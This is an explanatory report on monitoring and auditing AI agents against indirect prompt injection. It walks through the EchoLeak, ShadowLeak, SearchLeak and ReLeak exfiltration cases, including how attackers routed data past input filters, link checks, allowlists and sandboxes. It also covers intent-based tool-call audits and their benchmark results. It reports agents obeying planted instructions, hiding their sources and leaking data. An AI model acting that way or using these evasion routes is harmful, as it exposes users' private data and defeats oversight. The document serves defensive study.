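# Monitoring what AI agents send out and auditing what they do: detecting bulk exports and unexpected file operations

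## AI agents, prompt injection and what a monitor can see

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and act as well as answer. With permission to use a mailbox and a file store, for example, it can send messages, move files and change records. Organisations that run agents therefore need to know what they do. They can check what an agent sends out before it leaves, and they can record its actions and review them later. Security teams did both for human staff and ordinary software long before agents existed. Agents are harder to monitor, chiefly because a stranger can redirect one by writing something it will read.

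*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent takes in information, reasons about the next step, acts, takes in the result, and repeats until it reaches its goal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds the parts around the model: tools, outside data, memory, planning and permissions. Permissions limit the harm an agent can do. An assistant that can only read a calendar cannot delete a contract archive, even if someone persuades it to try.

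### One run, step by step

An AI office assistant might be able to read mail, search files and send messages. A manager could ask it to find the latest contract with a supplier and send the legal team a summary.

Zhang and colleagues divide a run into eight stages, which fit the example fairly well. The manager types the request (stage 1). The client, the ordinary software around the model, looks up the available tools (2) and passes the request and the tool list to the model as one long text (3), sometimes with stored notes or documents that seem relevant. The model responds with a plan, here to search the mailbox for the supplier's name (4). The client runs the search and gets back eleven emails (5). These middle stages can repeat. With the emails now in its text, the model outputs a request for a file and then a request to send a message. When nothing remains to do, the client assembles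 a final prompt (6), the model writes a closing reply (7) and the manager reads it (8).

Each request the model makes to a tool, such as to read a file, query a database or send an email, is a tool call. A run's trace is the ordered record of the initial request, the tool calls and their results, and the final reply. The model has no direct access to the mailbox. It writes a tool call and the client carries it out, so a check can run before the action is taken. This arrangement also has a weakness, because the eleven emails reach the model in the same stream of text as the manager's request.

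### Instructions planted in the data

Indirect prompt injection exploits that weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* identifies the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. In the example, an outsider might have sent one of the eleven emails and included a paragraph telling AI assistants to forward the contract to some address. The attack could work even if the manager never opened that email. Zhang and colleagues describe a destructive variant, in which a retrieved email claims that an earlier search failed and that the assistant should delete a project folder.

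*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to stop that attack by marking off the data so that the database engine never treats it as a command. A language model has no such separation between data and commands. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, including both the manager's request and the stranger's email. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its real instructions or by labelling outside content as data, but neither measure guarantees that the model will treat that content only as data.

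People do plant such instructions in web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases, added pages from two services that index internet-facing servers, and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as comments and headers. The largest group told the model to produce nonsense, and thousands more were meant to protect personal data or copyright, or to unmask bots. Only 13 were aimed at confidential information. The injections seldom worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page kept its structure.

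Google published a similar search in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It covered several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive that also supplied most of Khodayari and colleagues' pages. Google found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, and the few attempts at data theft were crude. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint released its own evidence in the same week.

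Google and Khodayari's team both started their searches from known phrases, so they would probably have missed an injection worded like ordinary business mail. They also did not search mailboxes, where an office assistant does much of its reading. Their figures show that prompt injection happens, but they are a poor guide to how many dangerous injections a company's agents will encounter.

### Why an input filter cannot be complete

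The obvious defence is an input filter, which checks text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of their cases, so a filter that stops only the common attacks is still useful. But the filter has to identify what a piece of free text is meant to achieve, and an attack can be worded in endless ways. David C warns against block lists because an attacker whose phrase is on the list can choose another.

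A filter that looks only at an email also lacks the context to judge whether the instructions in it are legitimate. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email that read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, with action items, and it worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. Ordinary office mail is full of instructions like "Please send this to finance." Whether a given instruction is legitimate depends on who sent it, what the manager wants and whether the meeting it mentions took place. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

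A stricter filter produces more false alarms, which are flags on legitimate activity or, here, legitimate text. Google's researchers found that a naive search for injection phrases mostly returned research papers and articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues discarded just over half of their 31,206 matches. The problem is worse because real injections are rare. In their Common Crawl sample, roughly one page in 124,000 carried a confirmed injection, so a filter that wrongly flagged one clean page in a thousand would raise more than a hundred false alarms for every real find. The ratio will differ in a company's mail, but staff who have to release harmless messages all day will still press for a looser filter.

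OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, as Fortune (2025) reported. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says much the same about Google's own office assistant. Vendors have a motive to lower expectations, but David C, who has no product to defend, also concludes that developers may never fully fix the problem.

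### What the outgoing side offers

A planted instruction does damage only when the agent acts on it, for example by sending out the contract or deleting files from the archive. OpenAI uses a framing from software security called source-sink analysis, in which an attacker needs both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Input filters guard the source, and output monitoring guards the sink by checking what the agent sends out, such as replies, links, uploads and messages, before or as it leaves.

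The sink is much easier to identify. The office assistant may have a dozen tools, but only a few can send, upload, write, move or delete anything. A call to one of those specifies a destination, an object and a size, which software can compare with known facts. It can check whether the address is inside the company, whether the manager has written to it before, and whether the call involves one contract or four thousand. These checks don't require interpreting the intent behind a paragraph in an email. Clever wording also helps the attacker less here, because stolen data is useless to them unless it ends up somewhere they can read it.

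ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url, designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI says most attacks of this type fail earlier because the model refuses, but gives no figure for how many of the rest Safe Url catches.

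Fixed limits are a safeguard that does not depend on a language model. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds. The employer assumes that some customers will lie, so it caps the refunds. David C also favours safeguards of this kind, and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An AI office assistant that had just read a stranger's email would then lose access to the company's files until it had finished with that email.

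Monitoring what an agent sends out has a serious limit, because a harmful step can look exactly like a legitimate one. Suppose the supplier's lawyer regularly receives contracts from the company, and a planted line leads the assistant to attach the copy with the company's negotiating notes. The address is familiar, the file is a contract and the size is ordinary. Detecting the error requires comparing the message with the manager's actual request, which a check on destination and size doesn't do. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a worse scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs "appear legitimate" because everything happens under the agent's trusted identity.

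An injection can do harm without sending anything to a suspicious destination. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,521 injections that tried to manipulate reputations, for instance by demanding a positive review. If one of those works on the office assistant, the right person receives a misleading summary of normal length. Replies can also leak secrets, as in the 2025 EchoLeak case, where an attack got past the input filter and sent data out in the reply.

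### Stopping an action and reconstructing it

Output monitoring happens while the agent is running, so it can stop an action. Auditing reconstructs the action afterwards from an audit log, a time-stamped record of who or what did which action to which data. The log is kept outside the agent's control. The Australian Signals Directorate treats live monitoring and interruption as one control and auditing after the task as another. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) separate the two more strictly in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. They call auditing "inherently post-hoc" and leave real-time enforcement out of scope.

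A monitor has to decide within moments, usually on a single tool call, and each false alarm delays somebody's work. An auditor can take a week to compare that call with everything before and after it, but by then the contract has already been sent. Reading the log soon after the events can shorten that delay. David C points out that attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal it early.

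Keeping the log outside the agent's control is more important than it may seem. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent can usefully record itself, but such a record proves little to anyone who doubts the agent. They want the receiving service, here the mail server, to record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. The Australian Signals Directorate would deny agents write access to logs and hold any request to delete them until a human approves. In one of its scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission for both tasks and carries them out.

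### What a useful record contains

For the message to the legal team, a record that would satisfy an auditor has ten fields.

| Field | In the example | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 | The order of events |
| Agent identity | Office assistant no. 3 | Whether the agent or an employee acted |
| Person it acts for | The manager | Whose authority the agent was using |
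| Tool | Send message | The kind of action |
| Arguments | Recipient, text, attachment | Exactly what the agent requested |
| Object touched | Contract, version 4 | Which data the action exposed or changed |
| Amount of data | One file, 2 MB | Whether this was one document or a bulk transfer |
| Destination | Legal team's address | Where the data went |
| Result | Delivered | Whether the attempt succeeded |
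| Content read just before | The eleven emails | Where the instruction may have come from |

Existing formats cover parts of this. The sample action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft includes the time, trace identifier, agent, user it acts for, target, operation and permission in force, but has no field for the amount of data or the result. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for a tool call's identifier and arguments. The log format in Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a commercial product, includes the user, agent, tool, resource and recipient, but by design excludes tool arguments, prompts and model responses.

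The record in the last row of the table is the most likely to be missing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes both the retrieved documents and the search text opt-in, so a team that doesn't turn them on will have no record of what the agent retrieved. There are decent reasons to leave them out. The conventions warn that the search text may be sensitive, and a log containing every email the assistant opened amounts to a second copy of the mailbox, which someone has to protect. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agent logs are also huge and repetitive, which makes the useful parts hard to find.

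Zhang and colleagues suggest a middle course: logging each retrieved document's identifier and source, along with a hash of the passage, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if the text does. An auditor can then check that the email is the one the agent read. If the instruction was on a web page that its owner has since edited, the hash will show that the text changed, but the auditor cannot recover the original words from it. If the log holds no trace of the content, it shows only that the manager's assistant sent a contract to an outside address, and the auditor cannot tell whether the cause was a stranger's instruction or the model's own mistake. Adding fields to the log does not help when an action is never logged, as happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

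## EchoLeak, 2025: a leak that passed the input filter and left in the reply

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and Teams chats that the employee can open. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. Researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published the details on 11 June under the name EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that its severity was 9.3 out of 10 and that customers did not need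 to do anything because Microsoft fixed it on its own side.

EchoLeak has no known victims. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers, but not how Microsoft established this. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, makes the weaker claim that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The significance of that lack of evidence depends on what the logs would have shown if someone had.

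### Three checks on the way out

The attacker's email led Copilot to include a picture in its reply, with internal information from Copilot's context written into the picture's web address. Browsers load pictures automatically, and to request this one, the browser had to send the whole address to a server, whose operator could then read the data in the server's log. This worked even if the picture didn't exist. Microsoft had checks at three points along this path, and all three failed.

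The first was an input filter, which inspected the incoming email. Ravia's team worded the email as instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the filter let it through.

Copilot's second check inspected the reply and removed links to outside websites before the employee could click them. It recognised the usual notation for a link but missed a less common one that the chat window also displayed as a link. It missed images written in the less common notation too.

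The third check was in the browser. A website can give the browser a Content Security Policy, which can list the domains from which it may load pictures. Copilot's list had dozens of entries, most of them Microsoft's own services. The browser checked only the domain in the address, which blocked direct requests to an attacker's server. The researchers then searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch a second address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and sites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found one in Teams that had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, as the list allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the data still in the address.

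### What a monitor could still have seen

The attack left signals that didn't depend on the email's wording. The model had read an email from outside the company, and its reply contained a web address with internal data in it. The address was for a picture nobody had asked for, and the browser requested it without a click.

Any of these can happen on an ordinary day, but the combination is suspicious. Ravia considers the main warning sign to be that text from an untrusted outsider made the model use trusted internal data without the employee's consent, which Aim Labs calls an "LLM scope violation". The researchers had written the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects, which might have given auditors a second, slower signal. An auditor with a list of the documents behind each reply might have noticed the same outside email under several unrelated questions.

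Some of the evidence also crossed the customer's own network, because the employee's browser made the first request. A web gateway that decrypts traffic could have logged the full address. One that doesn't would have recorded only a connection to Teams, which is routine on an office network. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing requests so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

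### Checks on links and addresses

Reddy and Gujral propose treating every reply as untrusted until it passes a set of checks. They would scan replies for secrets, flag unusual length or random-looking strings, restrict links to approved domains and separate outside content from internal data. They ran no experiments, so the results for EchoLeak below are only expectations based on how the attack worked.

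| Check | What it compares | Likely result for EchoLeak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data inside an address | Each address in the reply with the internal text Copilot had read | A match, if the check ran before the reply appeared | Encoding can hide the match |
| Unusual length or randomness | The address with those in normal replies | Uncertain, since it depends on how much data the attacker took | Short secrets fit in short addresses, and ordinary sharing links can be long |
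| New destination | The domain with those already in use | No flag, because the domain was Microsoft's | Trusted services can pass requests on |
| Internal data together with untrusted content | The origin of every text the model had read | A flag | Normal work mixes the two constantly |

The check for new destinations would have failed for the same reason as the browser's list. The request went to Teams, which is ordinary office traffic, so it would also have fitted any baseline (the normal range of activity against which a monitor measures unusual activity). The attacker's server appeared later in the address, as the location Teams was to fetch from. A check that extracts and tests every destination in an address might have caught the leak.

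Reddy and Gujral are more optimistic about lists. In a table that rates eight defences against the steps of the attack, they predict that a strict Content Security Policy would stop the zero-click leak and that monitoring for personal data and suspicious addresses would miss it. The first rating is hard to accept as it stands. Their strict policy would allow only the application's own domains, and only those it needs, but for Copilot these are Microsoft's domains, perhaps including the one that relayed the data. The low rating for monitoring makes sense if the monitor only raises an alert as the request goes out, but less sense if a scanner holds the reply back until the scan is finished.

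They also list a signed media proxy, a relay that loads a picture only if its address carries a valid, unexpired signature. This avoids having to decide which domains to trust. It would help only if the application signed the addresses of pictures it had chosen itself, and never an address the model had written.

The check for mixed content would have flagged EchoLeak, but it would also flag ordinary work, because people buy Copilot for tasks like summarising a supplier's email alongside the company's own contract. If every such reply triggered a warning, staff would soon ignore it. The check is more useful as a condition on another check. Once the model has read an outside email, the client could refuse to load any picture or outside link in the reply, and the employee would lose very little.

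### Why the reader of the reply was no safeguard

Copilot normally names the sources for its answers, so an employee might have noticed an unfamiliar email among them. The researchers removed that clue by writing an instruction in the email telling Copilot not to mention it. Reddy and Gujral note that the remaining trace looked like a broken link or image.

Even an alert reader could not have stopped the leak, because the browser sent the request as it displayed the reply. The user also had no chance to refuse the request, since browsers load images without an approval prompt.

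The instruction to leave out the email affected only what the model wrote. Ordinary software had retrieved the email in a separate search, and a log of that search would still have listed it. An auditor should therefore take the list of sources from the retrieval system, not from the reply.

### ShadowLeak and requests the customer cannot see

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a 2025 attack that, unlike EchoLeak, did not involve the employee's browser. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail. This attack also began with an email, which the agent read when the user asked for research on the day's messages. The agent then took an employee's name and address from another email and opened a URL that contained them.

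Deep Research opens web pages from OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the user's device or the company's network. The company's web gateway, device monitoring and browser rules therefore could not inspect it. The user did not see the data leave either, because it was not sent through the reply. At most, the company's mail system could have shown that ChatGPT had read the mailbox, which the user had asked it to do. Only OpenAI could have logged the web address that carried the data out.

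Radware notes that OpenAI limited the addresses from which ChatGPT would display images, but found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open for itself. The agent refused the researchers' first, direct attempts, and later ones worked only some of the time. It also would not put plain personal details in a web address, so the researchers had the model encode them first, and the software making the request received what looked like a harmless string. A scanner searching for the employee's name would have missed the encoded details too. The encoding was a standard one that anybody can reverse, so a scanner that decodes common formats before it searches would do better, at least until attackers choose a less common one.

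Radware reports that the final version of its attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. The restructuring email that OpenAI reprinted appears to be the same attack, but it worked half the time. Different versions of the email could explain the gap, and the attack was practical at either rate.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. A company that had connected its mailboxes during those weeks could not have told from its own records whether anything had leaked. It would have had to ask OpenAI, whose answer would have depended on which addresses it had logged and how long it kept them. A customer can settle both points in a contract before connecting a mailbox.

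### Microsoft's defences and the leaks of 2026

A month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) explained how it defends its products against indirect prompt injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Input filters are probabilistic, so Microsoft does not count on blocking every injection and focuses on limiting the damage. Customers can restrict which files Copilot may use, and Microsoft blocks known ways of leaking data, such as through images and certain untrusted links. Where neither is enough, a person has to approve the action. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

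This order of priorities is sensible, and it relies heavily on controlling what goes out. Microsoft also says that when someone reports a leak, it looks for variants and tries to prevent the whole class, though the leaks of 2026 suggest that this is difficult.

In June the security company Varonis disclosed a similar leak in Copilot's search for business customers. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link with instructions hidden in it. Like EchoLeak, the attack sent data out in the address of a picture. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any such picture into plain text, but it ran only once the reply was complete. Copilot shows its replies as it writes them, so the browser had already loaded the picture by then. An output check that runs after the picture has loaded can record the leak but not prevent it. Holding back the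 whole reply until the check has finished would make Copilot feel slower, but holding back only the pictures and links might be enough.

The request then went through Bing, whose image search fetches any address it receives. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted domains that Ravia published in 2025. Varonis advises companies to review such lists for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users, since data could leave through it. Its demonstration stole an email's subject line containing a security code. The subject line was a few dozen characters at most, so a length check would probably have let it through.

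Varonis followed this in August with CoSnitch, a bug that mainly affected the consumer version of Copilot. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall’assistente stesso* reports that the assistant itself sent the data out, in a web request that looked from outside like a normal page retrieval. In some cases the assistant kept working on the server after the user had closed the browser tab.

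On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by the team behind EchoLeak, which now belongs to Cato Networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts, and that Microsoft's input filter again failed to stop them. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that read like a routine business requirement.

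One of the three leaks was nearly a repeat, with a picture in the reply and Bing passing on the request. In another, Copilot wrote the address into a document and saved it to the company's file storage, where one of Microsoft's background services opened the address. The browser's list of domains has no effect on such a service. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the data could leave even after the chat had ended. A monitor that watched only replies would have missed this leak, and the customer's network logs would not have recorded it, because the request came from Microsoft's servers. But the document remains as evidence unless someone deletes it, so an auditor can find a file that Copilot created, containing an outside address with internal data in it.

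The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. It concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and so has a reason to say this, but a second leak through a picture and a Microsoft relay, 18 months after the first was fixed, strongly supports the claim. Other companies' products have similar weaknesses. The programmer Simon Willison has collected 45 posts on leaks of this kind, and his entries for 2026 include a hole in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic had designed to prevent such leaks.

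The last of the three ReLeak flaws did not involve a link. Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing network traffic, but the researchers got a program to send data straight to an outside server. Checking the links in a reply would not catch this. A monitor can instead examine the tool call that runs the program and whether anything the employee asked for required it. Radware, which is developing a product for protecting agents, recommends the same approach against ShadowLeak. It suggests tracking what the agent does, comparing that with what the user originally wanted, and blocking whatever does not fit. It gives no figures for how often such a comparison would be right.

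## Tests of checking each tool call against the user's request

Researchers have since tested several ways of comparing an agent's actions with the user's request. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested one on recorded runs of an older agent. Least privilege is the security rule that a program should have only the permissions its current job needs. The audit cut the attack success rate from 45.7 to 3.3 per cent, but it also flagged 40 per cent of tasks with no attack.

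### The AgentDojo benchmark

Shavit's recordings came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of prompt injection. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outsider. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 attack scenarios.

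Each scenario places the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

Shavit used published logs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The logs contain one clean run of each task and one attacked run of each scenario. All the attacks used the same style of message, which told the agent to do something else before the user's task. Shavit used 21 tasks to develop the audit and held out the other 76 for the results. The audit went through the recorded calls in order and gave a verdict on each. An attack counted as stopped if the audit flagged its first malicious call.

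### From the request to a plan

The audit starts before the agent has read anything. A language model, GPT-5.2, uses the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and a list of all the available tools to write a plan as a graph, G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R). V is the set of goals that the request involves, and E is the set of arrows, each pointing from one goal to another that must wait for it. For each goal, Λ lists the permitted tools, Π is a test that a call's arguments must pass, and R specifies whether the agent may repeat the goal. The model has seen no emails or web pages at this point, so an instruction planted in one cannot add a step to the plan.

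For the manager who wants a contract found and a summary sent to the legal team, the plan might have three goals: search the mail, open the file and send a message. The plan may restrict an argument only to values that the request determines. It can require the legal team's address if the manager typed that address, but it does not restrict the recipient if the agent has to look the address up.

Ordinary code then checks every call, with no language model involved:

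1. It blocks the call if no goal in the plan permits the tool.
2. It blocks the call as out of order if the only goals that permit the tool are still waiting for earlier ones.
3. It flags the call if the arguments fail the test.
4. It flags the call if its text overlaps with that of a call that failed one of these checks in the previous 30 seconds.

Another check, for calls that would make it possible to gain administrative powers, caught no attacks in the tests. Writing the plan takes a median of 3.6 seconds per task, and checking a call takes a median of 5.7 microseconds.

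In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an outsider, and in the recorded run GPT-4o obeyed it. The audit lets the two lookups through and blocks the email. Shavit had the model write each plan three times, and the result was the same with all three versions.

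### Why lookups of the user's own data can pass

Many of the false alarms were for harmless lookups, such as listing the channels in Slack. In one set of plans, the audit flagged 73 legitimate calls, 32 of which only read the user's own data. Shavit therefore sorted the 69 tools by hand into 44 that read the user's own mail, files, chats or accounts, 24 that write or send something, and one that fetches a web page. A revised version of the audit doesn't check calls to the 44 reading tools, because an injected search of the mailbox does no harm until the agent sends or changes something, which the audit still checks.

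The change cost no security at the step that does the damage. Measured there, attack success stayed at 2.0 per cent, while the share of benign tasks flagged fell from 40 to 32 per cent. (The 3.3 per cent figure is higher because it counts an attack as missed if the audit lets through its first malicious call, even a harmless search.)

Fetching a web page also seems like a lookup, but the page's address can carry data out, as it did in ShadowLeak. When Shavit let page fetches through as well, attack success at the harmful step rose to 5.8 per cent.

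Exempting read-only calls makes sense only if reading does no harm by itself. EchoLeak is a counterexample, because the data left through Copilot's reply. An audit of tool calls would have shown only permitted lookups, so replies need a separate check.

### Protection and false alarms, part by part

Shavit ran the audit with some of its rules switched off. These results are for the version that also checks lookups.

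| Rules in force | Attacks that still succeed | Benign tasks flagged or blocked | Benign tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Permitted tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Permitted tools and order | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| All | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The list of permitted tools gives most of the protection, but it is imprecise. Each plan listed about four tools, and 15 per cent of the clean runs used a tool that was not in the plan.

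Shavit considers the order rule the worst trade-off. Adding it to the tool and argument rules lowered attack success by 2.2 points but nearly doubled the share of benign tasks blocked. It also caused 26 of the 35 false alarms on the development tasks, compared with seven for missing tools and two for arguments. But on the held-out tasks, the argument rule raised the share of benign tasks flagged by about 17 points when added to the tool list, more than the 12 points added by the order rule. A failed argument test only raises a flag, which someone can clear, whereas the order rule blocks the call.

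A reasoning model then reviewed the flagged calls. It received the request, the plan and the earlier calls but none of the content that the agent had read, so text in an email could not reach it directly. It cleared 23 of the 73 false alarms and only one of the 238 flagged attack calls, an email search that the user's task could have required. With this reviewer, free lookups and no order rule, the audit flagged 21 per cent of benign tasks and let 5.3 per cent of attacks succeed.

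AgentDojo's tool filter, a much simpler defence, came close to the audit's results. The model sees only the user's request, picks the tools it needs, and then works without the others. In the published live runs, attacks succeeded 6.5 per cent of the time with the filter, and the agent completed as many clean tasks as it did without it. Shavit does not claim that the audit beats the filter. The filter does not help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17 per cent of their scenarios.

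Shavit also used long sessions assembled from the AgentDojo runs to compare the audit with detectors that learn a baseline of each user's normal activity. With false alarms fixed at 5 per cent of calls, the audit caught 76 per cent of the injected calls, and the baseline detectors caught between 7 and 12 per cent. When another person took over the account, the audit did no better than chance, because the intruder's own requests produced the plans. The best baseline detector caught 24 per cent of the intruder's calls.

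### Agent-Sentry: comparing a call with recorded runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) judges a call by what the agent has done before. It records where each argument came from: the user's request, a trusted source such as the contact list, or an untrusted one such as an incoming email. A classifier trained on recorded runs uses these origins and the sequence of calls to allow the call, block it or mark it as unclear. The system checks unclear calls against a list of recipients, accounts and similar values from earlier legitimate runs, and allows a call if its values are on the list and come from a trusted source. A language model decides the remaining cases by comparing the call with the request and reading a short excerpt of the content that supplied the value.

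Tracking where an address came from helps when a list of approved recipients fails. In one test, the user wants a calendar event deleted, and a planted instruction tells the agent to email Lily White, a contact the agent has good reason to email in other tasks. A plain list would have to either allow her address in every task or block it in every task. Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from untrusted content and refers the call to the language model, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

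AgentDojo has too few tasks to train a classifier, so Sequeira and colleagues generated 757 new ones for seven agents, four from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. They collected 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks. On tasks held out from training, Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8 per cent of the attacks and stopped 3.6 per cent of the legitimate runs. Only 3.1 per cent of actions reached the language model.

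The original, hand-written tasks were harder. A version that used simple rules instead of the trained classifier did best on them, blocking 93.2 per cent of attacks and stopping 12.9 per cent of legitimate runs on held-out tasks. When the classifier was trained only on the generated tasks, the system stopped 36 per cent of legitimate runs on the original ones.

The abstract gives better figures, with 94.3 per cent of attacks blocked and 95.1 per cent of legitimate runs allowed, but the rules were fitted and tested on the same runs. Sequeira and colleagues defend this as a fair comparison with rival systems, whose rules also draw on the whole benchmark. The held-out figures are more relevant to a company whose staff keep making new requests.

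Even those results may overstate how well Agent-Sentry works. The training data included attacks as well as legitimate runs, and the same attacker goals recur across the tasks, so the classifier had probably seen most of the test's attacker goals in training. Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent to report where each value came from, and the agent is what the attacker is trying to control. The system checks these reports against the source text, which Sequeira and colleagues say reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

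### ActGuard: tracing a call back to its cause

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, start from the proposed call and look for the text that prompted it. Each time the agent makes a call, it also predicts one to three tools that it may need next. If the next call uses some other tool, ActGuard does not block it, since plans change for good reasons. It splits what the agent has read into short passages, picks the five most relevant to the call and hides each in turn. A small language model estimates how hiding passage s changes the probability of the proposed tool f, compared with that of the likeliest predicted tool g:

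Δ(s) = [log P(f) − log P(f without s)] / |f| − [log P(g) − log P(g without s)] / |g|

Here |f| and |g| are the lengths of the tools' names in tokens. A positive score means the passage favoured the unexpected tool over the expected one. If the agent did predict the tool, ActGuard instead searches for the passages the arguments came from, because an attacker may change only the account number in an otherwise normal payment.

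A second model, the verifier, checks the suspect passages for planted instructions. ActGuard hides the passages where the verifier finds them and has the agent choose again, so the user's task can continue.

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on live agents. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 33.9 to 0.4 per cent, and the agent completed 68 per cent of the clean tasks, about the same as without ActGuard. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 51.1 to 2.1 per cent. Without the argument search, attack success in one AgentDyn setting was 24.5 per cent instead of 3.0. ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task.

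The paper does not report how many benign tasks ActGuard interrupted. The nearest figures are for the verifier, which found 97.4 per cent of the malicious passages on AgentDyn. Of the passages it marked as malicious, 87.5 per cent were malicious and the rest, about one in eight, were legitimate text.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Method | Compares the call with | Test | Attacks stopped | False alarms |
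|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege audit, all rules | A plan made from the request | Replay of GPT-4o on AgentDojo | 93% of those that had succeeded | 40% of benign tasks flagged |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, held-out tasks | Recorded runs | Replay of seven agents on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 93.2% of those that had succeeded | 12.9% of legitimate runs stopped |
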